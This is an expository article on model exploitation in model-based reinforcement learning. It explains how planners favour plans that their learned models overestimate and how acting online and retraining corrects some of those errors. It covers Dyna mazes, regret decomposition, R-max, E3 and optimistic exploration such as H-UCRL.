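# Self-correcting model exploitation in online model-based reinforcement learning

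## How an agent finds errors in its own model by acting on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The predictions are never perfect, and because the agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, it tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call this failure model exploitation. An agent that keeps acting and learning can partly remedy it through self-correction. The agent carries out the plan, gets less reward than the model predicted, and retrains the model on what happened, so acting on the error produces the data that removes it. Exploiting a faulty model can therefore work somewhat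 like deliberate exploration, though some errors are not corrected this way.

### States, rewards and learned models

At every time step the environment is in some state, such as an agent's square in a maze or the joint angles of a robot. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1 so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is 14 steps away adds about 0.49 to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

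Engineers use reinforcement learning when they don't know how the environment responds to actions and so can't compute a good policy by classical planning. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan et al., 2020) distinguishes two approaches. A model-free agent learns a policy or a table of values directly from experience. A model-based agent uses the same experience to fit a learned model, or world model, which estimates the next state and reward that follow each state and action. A planner then uses the model to search for actions with high predicted return. Some planners compare many sequences of actions before every move, while others train a policy on simulated experience that the model generates.

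### Why the best-looking plan tends to be overrated

Suppose a planner compares plans whose true values are v₁, v₂, and so on, and the model's predictions m₁, m₂, … are right on average, so that E[mᵢ] = vᵢ for every plan. The average of the highest prediction is at least as large as the highest of the averages:

E[max mᵢ] ≥ max E[mᵢ] = max vᵢ

The plan that the planner picks has a true value of at most max vᵢ. So on average its predicted value is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors can change which plan ranks first. Choosing the maximum causes this overestimation even when the model has no upward bias, because the planner is more likely to pick a plan if that plan's error is positive.

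The effect grows with the number of plans. If every plan is worth exactly 50 points and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the highest prediction will average about 65 among ten plans, 75 among a hundred, and 82 among a thousand. A planner that compares more plans using the same model therefore ends up with a more inflated prediction.

The model's errors are also larger in some parts of the environment than in others. Suppose half of the thousand plans run through parts where the agent has plenty of data and the typical error is 2 points, and the other half through parts where it has little data and the typical error is 10. The plan that the planner chooses will almost always come from the second half, so the planner steers the agent towards the parts where the model has the least data. This is purely a defect if the agent never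 gets new data, but otherwise those are often the parts where more data would help the most.

Unlike an overestimate, an underestimate of a plan's value goes uncorrected, because the agent chooses a different plan and does not collect the observations that would reveal the error.

### The name, and an example of exploitation without correction

Researchers worried about the problem well before they settled on a name for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which defines exploitation formally and proves it essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, traces the term's history and finds no single origin. Related terms such as "model bias" and "compounding error" came from control theory and were in use by the early 2010s. Late in that decade, researchers in deep reinforcement learning began to describe policies as exploiting the regions where a learned model had little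 data. The phrase "model exploitation" took hold after *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), by Michael Janner and colleagues. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) uses "exploiting" in a different sense, proposing to use a model's estimates of its own uncertainty to avoid relying on its mistakes.

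Current papers use the term "model exploitation" fairly uniformly. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models using preferences, defines it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

In a 2018 experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber fitted a model to 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, it found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs fade as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game. When the model was almost deterministic, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps inside it but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 for a player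 that moved at random. Adding randomness to the model made its errors harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller scored 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game.

In these runs Ha and Schmidhuber fitted the model once and did not retrain it on the games that the controller lost, though they sketched a repeated version of the procedure for harder tasks. They relied on extra noise, rather than correction, to keep the controller from exploiting the model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says that learned models, unlike model-free methods, have no trial-and-error mechanism to correct their errors. This fairly describes a planner that uses only a fixed model, but it is too strong for an agent that keeps returning to the environment, as the agents Richard Sutton had built by 1990 did.

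### Plan, act, observe, retrain

Sutton called his design Dyna. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, applied one learning rule both to real experience and to hypothetical experience from a learned model, and switched between the two all the time. The simplest member of the family, Dyna-Q, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the estimated value of taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the textbook version it loops through these steps:

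1. In the current state s, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.
3. It updates the model, which is a table. The entry for s and a now holds r and s′, and whatever stood there before is gone.
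4. It plans. It picks a state and an action at random from those it has already tried, looks up the predicted result, and applies the update from step 2 as if the event had really taken place. It does this n times and then acts again.

Sutton and Barto show how much the fourth step, planning, contributes in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. Their agent moves through a maze of 47 open squares and receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. Without planning, it took about 25 trips to get close to the best route. With five planning steps per real step it took about five trips, and with fifty it took only three. Planning helps because it spreads what the agent learns at the goal back along the whole route, while an agent that doesn't plan learns only about the last square before the goal from its first successful trip.

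The agent learns about changes for the worse in the same way. When an action no longer leads where it used to, trying it once overwrites its table entry, and the planning steps that follow lower the estimated value of every route that depended on the old outcome.

### The argument, and a maze that bears it out

The chapter's section "When the Model Is Wrong" gives the argument for self-correction in its original form. Sutton and Barto write that a model can be wrong because the environment is random and the agent has seen few samples, because the model has generalised badly from its data, or because the environment has changed since the agent last observed it. In each case planning produces a suboptimal policy, but sometimes following that policy soon reveals the error. They expect this mostly when the model predicts more reward, or better next states, than the environment can provide. The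 agent follows its plan to exploit these apparent opportunities and "in doing so discovers that they do not exist".

Sutton and Barto write only that this "tends to happen", and they offer no theorem. Their demonstration is the blocking maze, which Sutton had already used in 1990. For the first 1,000 time steps, a short path leads from the start to the goal around the right-hand end of a barrier. Then that path closes and a longer one opens around the left-hand end. Sutton ran three agents for 2,000 further steps, each with ten planning steps per real step, and averaged the results over 50 runs. All three had learned the short path before it closed, and afterwards they stopped receiving reward. The two Dyna-Q-type agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

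One bump into the new wall is enough to correct the table, so most of the eight-hundred-step delay probably has another cause. After the change, the model overestimated the right-hand path and lacked the left-hand one. Acting on the plan exposed the first error almost immediately but didn't reveal the second, so the agent had to wander behind the barrier until it found the gap. Having no known route to the goal helped the agent search, because planning then pushes all the estimated values down towards zero, and no action stands out as worth repeating.

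The third agent, Dyna-AHC, got almost no reward after the change. It stores its policy separately from its value estimates and gradually strengthens or weakens each action tendency. Sutton does not explain the failure, but 1,000 steps of practice had probably made the old tendencies too strong to fade in the time available. In the textbook's account of the maze, the agents recover after wandering for a while, with no mention of this exception. The exception matters because an agent can have correct data in its model and still behave as if it did not.

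### The shortcut that ordinary Dyna-Q never finds

In the second maze the environment improves. At first the only route is a long one around the left of the barrier. After 3,000 steps a shorter path opens on the right, and the long one stays open. Ordinary Dyna-Q never switched to the shorter path in the next 3,000 steps. Its model didn't include the shortcut, and the old route kept giving exactly the reward the model predicted, so the agent observed nothing that contradicted the model. Sutton and Barto point out that the more the agent plans with the outdated model, the less likely it is to step to the right.

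Occasional random actions help little. The textbook's first maze uses ε = 0.1 and has four possible moves, so the agent takes any particular move it does not currently favour with probability 0.025. If the discovery took five such moves in a row, the chance of making it on any one attempt would be about one in a hundred million.

A variant called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. It records, for each state and action, the number of time steps τ since the agent last tried that action there in reality. During planning it treats the predicted reward r as if it were

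r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. The reasoning is that the longer an action has gone untried, the greater the chance that its result has changed. To take an illustrative κ of 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. It grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling, so every neglected action that the agent can still reach becomes attractive in the end. And because the bonus enters the planning updates, it spreads backwards like any other reward, which lets the agent plan a long walk whose only purpose is to test something at the far end. Dyna-Q+ also considers actions that it has never tried, on the initial assumption that they earn nothing and leave it where it is.

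In effect, the bonus deliberately turns an underestimate into an overestimate, which the ordinary cycle can then correct. But Sutton noticed that Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate during the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment because it kept rechecking things that had not changed. He expected it to eventually fall behind plain Dyna-Q in any environment that stays the same.

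### The same cycle in later agents

Most of this work no longer uses tables, but it keeps the same cycle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "Dyna" as a general name for training a model-free learner on synthetic data from a learned model, and warns in the same chapter that agents can exploit model errors, with potentially catastrophic results. Roboticists call the corrective half of the cycle data aggregation. In 2020, Ibarz and colleagues recommended collecting more real-world data and retraining the model whenever the planner exploits its inaccuracies, as one of several tools against exploitation.

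Agents that run the cycle can end up with predictions quite close to reality. In 2019 Janner and colleagues tested an agent that retrained a group of neural-network models on its own fresh experience and kept its simulated runs short. Predicted and actual returns were highly correlated for a trained policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Across their other tasks, the models tended to underestimate the real return. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

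Both papers attribute the small gap mainly to short prediction horizons, and *Dream-MPC* adds that replanning at every step may also help. They may well be right, but a comparison made with a trained policy can't show whether the planner never exploited the model or did so early on, before training removed the errors. In the 2019 agent, retraining continued throughout.

### What the argument takes for granted

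To correct its model, an agent needs new data from the places where the model is wrong. An online agent, which collects data during training, gets data only where its policy goes, which is why the shortcut stayed hidden. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it gets no new data. Its planner can favor an imaginary opportunity as strongly as any other planner can, but the agent never tests that opportunity by acting.

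The agent must also survive the test. In the mazes, mistakes do little harm, because a bump into a wall wastes only one time step and the agent returns to the start for another try when it reaches the goal. Schneider's simulated task of 1996 was to move a cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. A controller that fitted its model to 50 data points and then treated it as correct succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data. A crash in a simulator loses only a trial, but Schneider had industrial production lines in mind, where it would be a disaster, so he built a controller that allowed for the model's uncertainty. Starting 17 units away, this controller never dropped the pole, and its cost fell from 12,393 on the first trial to 6,270 on the third as new data came in. It could keep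 learning only because it avoided the boldest plans available under its model.

The agent must also be able to observe the result of its action. In the mazes, it always knows exactly which square it is in and what reward it has received, and Sutton listed this knowledge of the state among the limitations of his results. Without it, the agent can keep acting and retraining without correcting its model. If its sensors register a closed path as open, or a failed attempt as a success, the retraining data match the faulty prediction and the model keeps its error.

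## Why acting on an overestimated plan exposes the error

Sutton and Barto did not prove that an agent pursuing an opportunity that exists only in its model will discover the error. A short calculation provides most of the proof and also shows which mistakes an agent can repeat forever without noticing.

### A visible gap and a hidden shortfall

Suppose an agent makes the same trip every day and can take a road, a bridge or a tunnel. Its learned model predicts a return of 5 for the road, 9 for the bridge and 4 for the tunnel. The actual returns are 5 for the road, 2 for the bridge and 8 for the tunnel. For simplicity, the returns never vary, and each trip corrects only the prediction for the route the agent took.

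The regret of a policy is the return that the agent loses by following it instead of the best one. Let v(π) be the true value of a policy π, and m(π) the value that the model predicts for it. If π̂ is the policy that the planner chooses and π* is the best policy, adding and subtracting m(π̂) splits the regret in two:

v(π*) − v(π̂) = [v(π*) − m(π̂)] + [m(π̂) − v(π̂)]

The right-hand bracket is the predicted value of the chosen policy minus its true value. This is a visible gap, because the agent can compare the prediction with what it receives, over several trips if the payoffs are random. The left-hand bracket is the best true value, v(π*), minus the predicted value of the chosen policy. This is a hidden shortfall, because the agent doesn't know v(π*).

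| Trip | Route | Predicted | Received | Hidden shortfall | Visible gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bridge | 9 | 2 | 8 − 9 = −1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 6 |
| All later trips | Road | 5 | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 |

On the first trip the agent takes the bridge, and its return is 6 below that of the best route and 7 below the model's prediction. Retraining lowers the model's estimate for the bridge to 2, which leaves the road with the highest estimate. The agent then takes the road on every trip and gets 3 less than the best route would return, even though the model predicts the road's return exactly.

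In general, if m(π̂) is at least v(π*), the hidden shortfall is zero or negative, so the regret can't exceed the visible gap. So if the agent's regret is large, it will also see a large gap between its return and the model's prediction, which shows that the model is wrong.

The planner picks the policy with the highest prediction, so m(π̂) is at least m(π*). The hidden shortfall is therefore at most v(π*) − m(π*), the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy. A model that doesn't underestimate the best policy meets the condition, however wrong it is about the others. The condition can also hold by luck. On the first trip, the model underestimated the tunnel by 4, but the condition held because the bridge's inflated prediction of 9 happened to exceed the tunnel's true value of 8. Once the bridge's prediction was corrected, the condition no longer held.

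Janner and colleagues found that predicted and actual returns agreed closely on Hopper. That comparison measured only the visible gap, so the hidden shortfall could have been any size.

### Tracing the gap to the states the agent visits

A gap of 7 for a whole trip shows that the model is wrong somewhere. To correct it, the agent needs data from the steps that the model predicts wrongly, and the trip always provides this data.

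Fix the chosen policy, and let m(s) and v(s) be its predicted and true values from state s. The prediction is consistent with the model, which means that m(s) equals the predicted reward r̂(s, a) plus γ times the predicted average of m over next states. Now run the policy in the real environment, where it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The prediction at the start can be written as a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel:

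m(s₀) = [m(s₀) − γm(s₁)] + [γm(s₁) − γ²m(s₂)] + [γ²m(s₂) − γ³m(s₃)] + …

Mathematicians call this telescoping. Subtract the return that the agent really gets, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and each time step t contributes γᵗ[m(sₜ) − rₜ − γm(sₜ₊₁)]. Finally, replace m(sₜ) by the model's own account of it and average over the randomness in the environment. The result is

m(s₀) − v(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (reward error at sₜ, aₜ + transition error at sₜ, aₜ) ]

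The reward error is the predicted reward minus the average real reward. The transition error is γ times the difference between the average of m(s′) over the model's predicted next states and its average over the real next states. A wrong prediction of the next state therefore affects this error only if it changes the predicted value.

The bridge example shows how this works, ignoring discounting. The drive to the river has a reward of −1, as the model predicts. The model then predicts a free crossing to a motorway, from which the rest of the trip is worth 10, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. In reality, the crossing has a toll of 2 and leads to an old town, from which the rest of the trip is worth only 5, so the agent gets −1 − 2 + 5 = 2. The model already had the right value for the old town and was wrong only about the crossing. Its reward error of 2 and transition error of 10 − 5 = 5 add up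 to the gap of 7. Because the agent has just made that crossing, its new data contain both the toll and the old town.

The formula takes its expectation over the real environment, so it sums only on-policy errors, which are those at states and actions the policy actually encounters. The same gap also equals a sum of errors along the imagined trip over the motorway, with the roles of the model and the environment swapped and the transition errors measured with v instead of m. Both formulas are correct, but only the first sums errors where the agent collects data.

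A large gap also sets a minimum for the average size of the errors. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the weighted average size of the error per step must be at least (1 − γ) times the gap. With γ = 0.95, a gap of 7 requires an average of at least 0.35. The model can still have errors when the gap is zero, because positive errors at some steps can cancel negative ones at others. Retraining can correct these errors too, because the agent visits the places where they occur and retraining normally fits each transition separately.

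Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proved the undiscounted version for tasks of fixed length. Their lemma covers any estimates of action values, whether or not they come from a model, provided the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. The error at each step is the action's estimated value minus the average, over real outcomes, of the sum of the reward and the highest estimate at the next state. Osband and colleagues call this the on-policy Bellman error, after the Bellman equation, which correct values satisfy at every step. They split the regret in the same way and call the hidden shortfall "pessimism", even if nobody lowered the estimate on purpose.

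For an agent that plans exactly in its learned model, the Bellman error is the reward error plus the transition error. An agent that plans only a little between actions, as Dyna does, may also act on stored values that its model no longer supports. *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2019) analysed agents that start with optimistic values, look one step ahead, and update the value of each state they pass through. It showed that the gap between predicted and actual return is at most the model errors along the path plus the amount by which that episode's updates are expected to lower the stored values. So if such an agent falls far short of its prediction, the episode exposes errors in the model, lowers the stored values, or both.

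If the model is exact, only the lowering of stored values remains. The agent lowers overestimated values by acting on them, and the total amount they can fall is limited. In an environment with S states, episodes of H steps and rewards of at most 1, stored values start at H or below and never rise. Efroni and colleagues showed that the agent's total expected regret is therefore at most SH², however many episodes it runs. With ten states and five-step episodes, the limit is 250.

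### The simulation lemma

The calculation works in the other direction too: if the errors are small everywhere, the gap is small for every policy. Researchers call this the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give one with explicit constants. Suppose that real rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, that no predicted reward is off by more than εᵣ, and that for each state and action the errors in the probabilities of the next states add up to at most εₘ. Then for every policy π

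|m(π) − v(π)| ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₘRmax/(2(1 − γ)²)

The second term is divided by (1 − γ)² because a wrong transition can make the agent lose all future value, and this can happen at every step. If Rmax = 1 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is 2.1 at γ = 0.95, where the highest possible value is 20. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 50.5 out of a possible 100, which is useless for most purposes.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the lemma depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure or keep small in practice. The telescoped sum is less demanding because it counts errors only at the states and actions the policy visits. The guarantees below still depend on the lemma, because it shows how accurate an entry in the model must be before the agent can rely on it.

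### Why nothing corrects the tunnel

The agent on the road has a hidden shortfall of 3 and no visible gap, and more trips along the road won't change either number. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that shows where the trouble lies. They fit a model to data from some training distribution, plan with it, and compare the resulting policy with any competitor. The extra cost of the learned policy is at most the planner's own error plus

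½ (c_learned + c_competitor) × H × ε

Here ε is the model's average prediction error on the training distribution, and H is a scale factor that grows with the horizon. Each c measures a policy's mismatch with the training distribution as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the training distribution. If a policy visits a pair that the data never cover, that policy's c is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

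Acting and retraining controls c_learned, because the new data come from the learned policy, but it doesn't reduce c_competitor. If the competitor is the tunnel and the agent never drives through it, the bound doesn't limit how much better the tunnel could be. Ross and Bagnell accept that this factor is inevitable, and their algorithm takes half of its samples from the current policy and half from a separate exploration distribution, such as expert demonstrations. In this example, the exploration data would have to include drives through the tunnel.

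This can happen even when the model is not biased against the best policy. Osband and colleagues describe a diver who starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. Each step to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. A model that averages over the two possibilities predicts a reward of 0 for the chest, which is a reasonable estimate, but the step penalties make the predicted return of going there negative, so the planner avoids it. If the chest holds treasure, the diver misses a return of 0.99 per episode and never observes anything that contradicts the model.

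As in the shortcut maze, random moves help little here. For N = 50, a diver who moves at random needs about 10¹⁵ episodes on average to reach the chest. A diver who assumes there is treasure until proved wrong learns the best policy within N episodes.

### R-max: treating the unknown as highly rewarding

An agent can succeed by making sure that its model never underestimates the value of the best policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned this idea into a general algorithm with a proof. Earlier agents had used optimistic starting values as a rule of thumb, and Sutton's exploration bonus for Dyna is a related method.

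R-max keeps a complete model of the environment, most of it fictitious at the start. A state-action pair is unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times, K. In the model, every unknown pair gives Rmax, the highest possible reward, and leads to an imaginary state that gives Rmax forever. The agent plans T steps ahead in this model and follows the plan until it has taken all T steps or a pair reaches K visits. When a pair reaches K visits, it becomes known, and its observed frequencies replace its fictitious entry in the model. The agent then plans again. It always exploits its model and has no separate exploration rule.

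With Rmax = 10 and K = 1, the predictions for all three routes start at 10. The agent tries each route once, because the 10 predicted for an untried route is higher than any reward it has seen, and then stays with the tunnel. Its total regret is 9, with 3 from the road and 6 from the bridge. The agent that started with predictions of 5, 9 and 4 has a regret of 6 on the first trip and 3 on each trip after it, for a total of 303 after a hundred trips, even though its initial predictions were closer to the truth.

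The main step in the proof is a lemma that Brafman and Tennenholtz call "implicit explore or exploit". Suppose for now that the known entries are exactly right, and let the return be the average reward per step over T steps. Let p be the probability that the agent tries at least one unknown pair during those steps.

1. The fictitious model pays at least as much as the real environment everywhere, so the best value in it is at least the best true value. The hidden shortfall is zero or negative.
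2. Runs that stay among known pairs have the same probability and the same reward in the model and in reality. Only runs that touch an unknown pair can create a visible gap, and each of them can be off by at most Rmax. The gap is at most p × Rmax.
3. The regret is therefore at most p × Rmax. For any tolerance α, either the agent is within α of the best policy, or it has a probability of at least α/Rmax of trying an unknown pair.

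With Rmax = 10 and α = 1, an agent that earns over 1 less per step than the optimal policy has at least a 10% chance of learning something in each block of T steps. There are finitely many state-action pairs and each needs only K visits, so the agent does badly in a limited number of blocks and is near-optimal in the rest. This argument assumes that known entries are exactly right, but by the simulation lemma they only need to be accurate enough, which K visits ensure with high probability.

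Brafman and Tennenholtz proved all this for games against an opponent, which include single-agent problems as a special case. In a game, the agent can't tell in advance which of the two outcomes it will get, because the opponent may steer it away from the unknown pairs. If that happens, the agent stays among known pairs, where the predictions are right, so it collects the high return it planned for.

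### E3: treating the unknown as worth reaching

R-max simplified an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh, named E3 for "explicit explore or exploit". E3 makes the choice between exploring and exploiting openly, and its model isn't optimistic at all. In a state that it doesn't yet know well, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state becomes known. When the agent arrives in a known state, it makes two plans using only the known part of the environment:

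- The exploitation plan looks for the highest return when everything outside the known states pays nothing.
- The exploration plan looks for the highest probability of leaving the known states within T steps.

Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the plans must be good. Each possible run of the best policy in the real environment either stays among the known states or leaves them. If the runs that stay account for all but α of the policy's expected return, the exploitation plan can do about as well as that policy. Otherwise, the runs that leave contribute more than α. Since no run can have a return above the maximum G, the best policy must leave with a probability of more than α/G, and the exploration plan can leave with at least the same probability.

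In the simplest version of E3, the agent is told the best achievable return, so it can detect when its plan falls short. A driver who knew that some route gave a return of 8 wouldn't settle for a road that gave 5, even if the road matched every prediction. Without that number, the agent has to explore for as long as it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, and it exploits only when that chance has become too small to matter. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest a compromise in which the agent mostly exploits and only sometimes carries out an exploration plan.

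R-max and E3 achieve the same result differently. R-max raises the prediction until it is at least as high as the best true value, while E3 leaves the prediction low and checks directly whether the unknown part of the environment could make up the difference.

### What the guarantees need

Both proofs assume that the agent can always tell which state it is in, and Brafman and Tennenholtz also require that it see the payoffs. Both proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action and fixed probabilities behind each entry, so enough visits are guaranteed to bring the entry close to the truth. Neural networks share parameters between states, so repeated visits don't guarantee accuracy in the same way. The planner must also find a plan that is close to the best in the model, or the argument that m(π̂) is at least m(π*) fails.

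R-max also needs an upper limit on the reward. If the limit were 4 in the route example and the agent took the road first, it would receive 5, assume 4 for each of the two untried routes, and never try them. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest raising the limit whenever a reward reaches it, which would solve the problem in this example, but they note that this needs a more rigorous justification.

The limit doesn't have to be the same everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) lets the agent start from any values at least as high as the true ones. The closer these are to the true values, the less the agent has to explore. If it knew from the start that the bridge's reward couldn't exceed 7, it would try the road and the tunnel, settle on the tunnel, which gives 8, and never cross the bridge. Its total regret would fall from 9 to 3.

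The number of visits in the proofs is enormous. For an environment with ten states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards up to 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the R-max paper requires about 64 billion visits to a single entry before it counts as known. Strehl and colleagues proved a tighter bound for the discounted case. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which R-max is more than ε worse than optimal is at most

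S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

for S states and A actions. That is still a worst case, and the authors of all three papers warn that practical problems may look quite different. People who use R-max choose much smaller thresholds.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) still uses this principle. It adapts R-max to tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent has done so far, such as visiting several places in the right order. Plain R-max has to relearn the effect of every action at each stage of the task. The adapted version, QR-Max, keeps separate visit counts for the environment and for progress through the task, so it can reuse what it learns about a corridor in the first stage when it reaches the fifth. QR-Max has the same kind of guarantee as R-max, and in the paper's tests it needed ten to a hundred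 times less experience than R-max and several other methods. Practical optimistic algorithms for larger problems have to give up more of the theoretical guarantees.

The last assumption is that the agent can return to a state after making a mistake there. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a state with one good action, where every other action leads somewhere with a very low value. An agent with no prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action the first time, so it can learn what to do there only if it can return. They therefore consider their results most interesting for environments where the agent can always reach every state from every other.

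Strehl and colleagues can do without this condition only because they count mistakes by comparing the agent's policy at each step with the best policy from its current state. If the agent enters a trap, from which it can no longer reach good outcomes, the step that took it there counts as a mistake. After that, the agent counts as near-optimal as long as it does as well as it can there. Their definition therefore limits the number of bad steps but not how much reward the agent can lose through any one of them.

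## How accidental optimism compares with deliberate exploration

An agent that explores optimistically raises its predictions on purpose wherever it lacks data. Exploiting a faulty model has the same effect only if the model's error happens to favour a plan worth testing. Experiments since 2020 have shown that agents that rely on these chance errors often miss good plans when rewards are rare or actions are penalised.

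### Greedy, optimistic and random choices of model

Suppose an agent knows a plan that returns 5 per episode and has never tried another plan that would return 6. Its estimate for the untried plan is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The agent learns a plan's exact value from one trial.

A greedy planner uses a single fitted model, or the average of several, and chooses the plan with the highest estimate. The estimate for the untried plan has a 69% chance of being above 5, in which case the agent tries the plan and keeps it. In the other 31% of cases, the agent stays with the known plan, earns 1 less per episode than it could, and never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

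An optimistic planner works with a confidence set, which contains every model that fits the data reasonably well. It picks the plan with the highest return under the most favourable model in the set. If the set extends two standard deviations to either side of the estimate, optimism adds 4 to the untried plan's estimated return, and the agent misses that plan only 0.6% of the time.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over models. Before each episode, the agent draws one model at random and plans as if it were correct. Suppose the estimate for the untried plan is an unlucky 4. Each draw then has a 31% chance of putting the plan above 5, so the agent will probably try it within a few episodes, and the chance that it hasn't after ten is 2.5%. The agent replaces an unlucky draw in the next episode, but a greedy planner may never correct an unlucky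 error in its model.

Only the optimistic rule guarantees that the agent won't overlook the best policy. As long as the confidence set contains the real environment, the highest return over all policies and models in the set can't be lower than the best true return, so the hidden shortfall is never positive. With posterior sampling, the shortfall is zero only on average. Given the data, the real environment and the sampled model follow the same probability distribution, so their best returns have the same average. This assumes that the environment was drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior makes the real environment very unlikely, the agent may take a long time to sample a favourable model.

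The guarantee requires extra trials. If the untried plan were worth only 2, the optimistic agent would still test it 69% of the time, compared with 7% for the greedy agent.

### H-UCRL: exploiting an error that the designer put there

In a robot task, the confidence set contains infinitely many models, and searching it together with all policies is intractable in general. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a way to make an ordinary greedy planner do the search. For every state and action, their model gives a mean prediction μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ. The σ measures only epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. They assume that the true dynamics lie within βσ of μ everywhere, for some constant β. Apart from random noise, every plausible model then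 has the form

next state = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η

where η has one component, between −1 and 1, for each number that describes the state. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, treats η as a set of extra controls and calls them hallucinated. It repeats these steps:

1. The planner searches for the actions and the values of η that together give the highest predicted return. Using η costs nothing.
2. The agent carries out the actions and ignores η, which has no counterpart in the real environment.
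3. The agent refits the model to the new data. Where σ has shrunk, η can move the next prediction less.

If the model predicts a speed of 2.0 with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, H-UCRL's planner may assume any speed from 1.8 to 2.2. It thus exploits its model as hard as any greedy planner does, but the errors it exploits always include the most favourable ones consistent with the data.

Curi and colleagues also proved a bound on the total regret over T episodes of N steps:

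regret ≤ O( Lᴺ βᴺ √(T N³ I) )

Here L measures how sharply σ can change between neighbouring states, and I is the largest total squared uncertainty the agent could encounter in T episodes. If I grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode goes to zero. Curi and colleagues proved that it does for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give an error bar with each prediction, but there is no such proof for neural networks in general. The bound is also too loose to be much help in estimating how long learning takes. In one of their tasks an episode lasts 400 steps, so with β = 2 the factor βᴺ alone is about 10¹²⁰.

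### Where greedy planning gets stuck

The experiments are more informative than the bound. In that 400-step task, a motor has to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright, and the agent gets no reward until the pendulum is nearly upright. Curi and colleagues added a penalty for large actions and varied its weight. Without a penalty, greedy planning, posterior sampling and H-UCRL all solved the task, because random motion was enough to find the reward. At a weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded in only some runs. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, and the greedy agent left the pendulum hanging.

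The greedy agent failed because it underestimated the reward for attempting the swing. It averaged over all plausible models, and the average reward was smaller than the penalty for the effort. Osband's diver declines to look inside the chest for the same reason. Leaving the pendulum alone returns the zero reward that the model predicts, so the agent gets no evidence of its error.

In a smaller example from the same paper, a greedy agent can get stuck even without a penalty. The agent adjusts a single setting and fits a Gaussian process that predicts 0 for any setting far from its data. As soon as one setting returns more than 0, every distant setting looks worse, and the greedy agent repeats the same choice forever, even if it has found only a minor local peak. With β = 2, the agent gets close to the best setting after a few trials.

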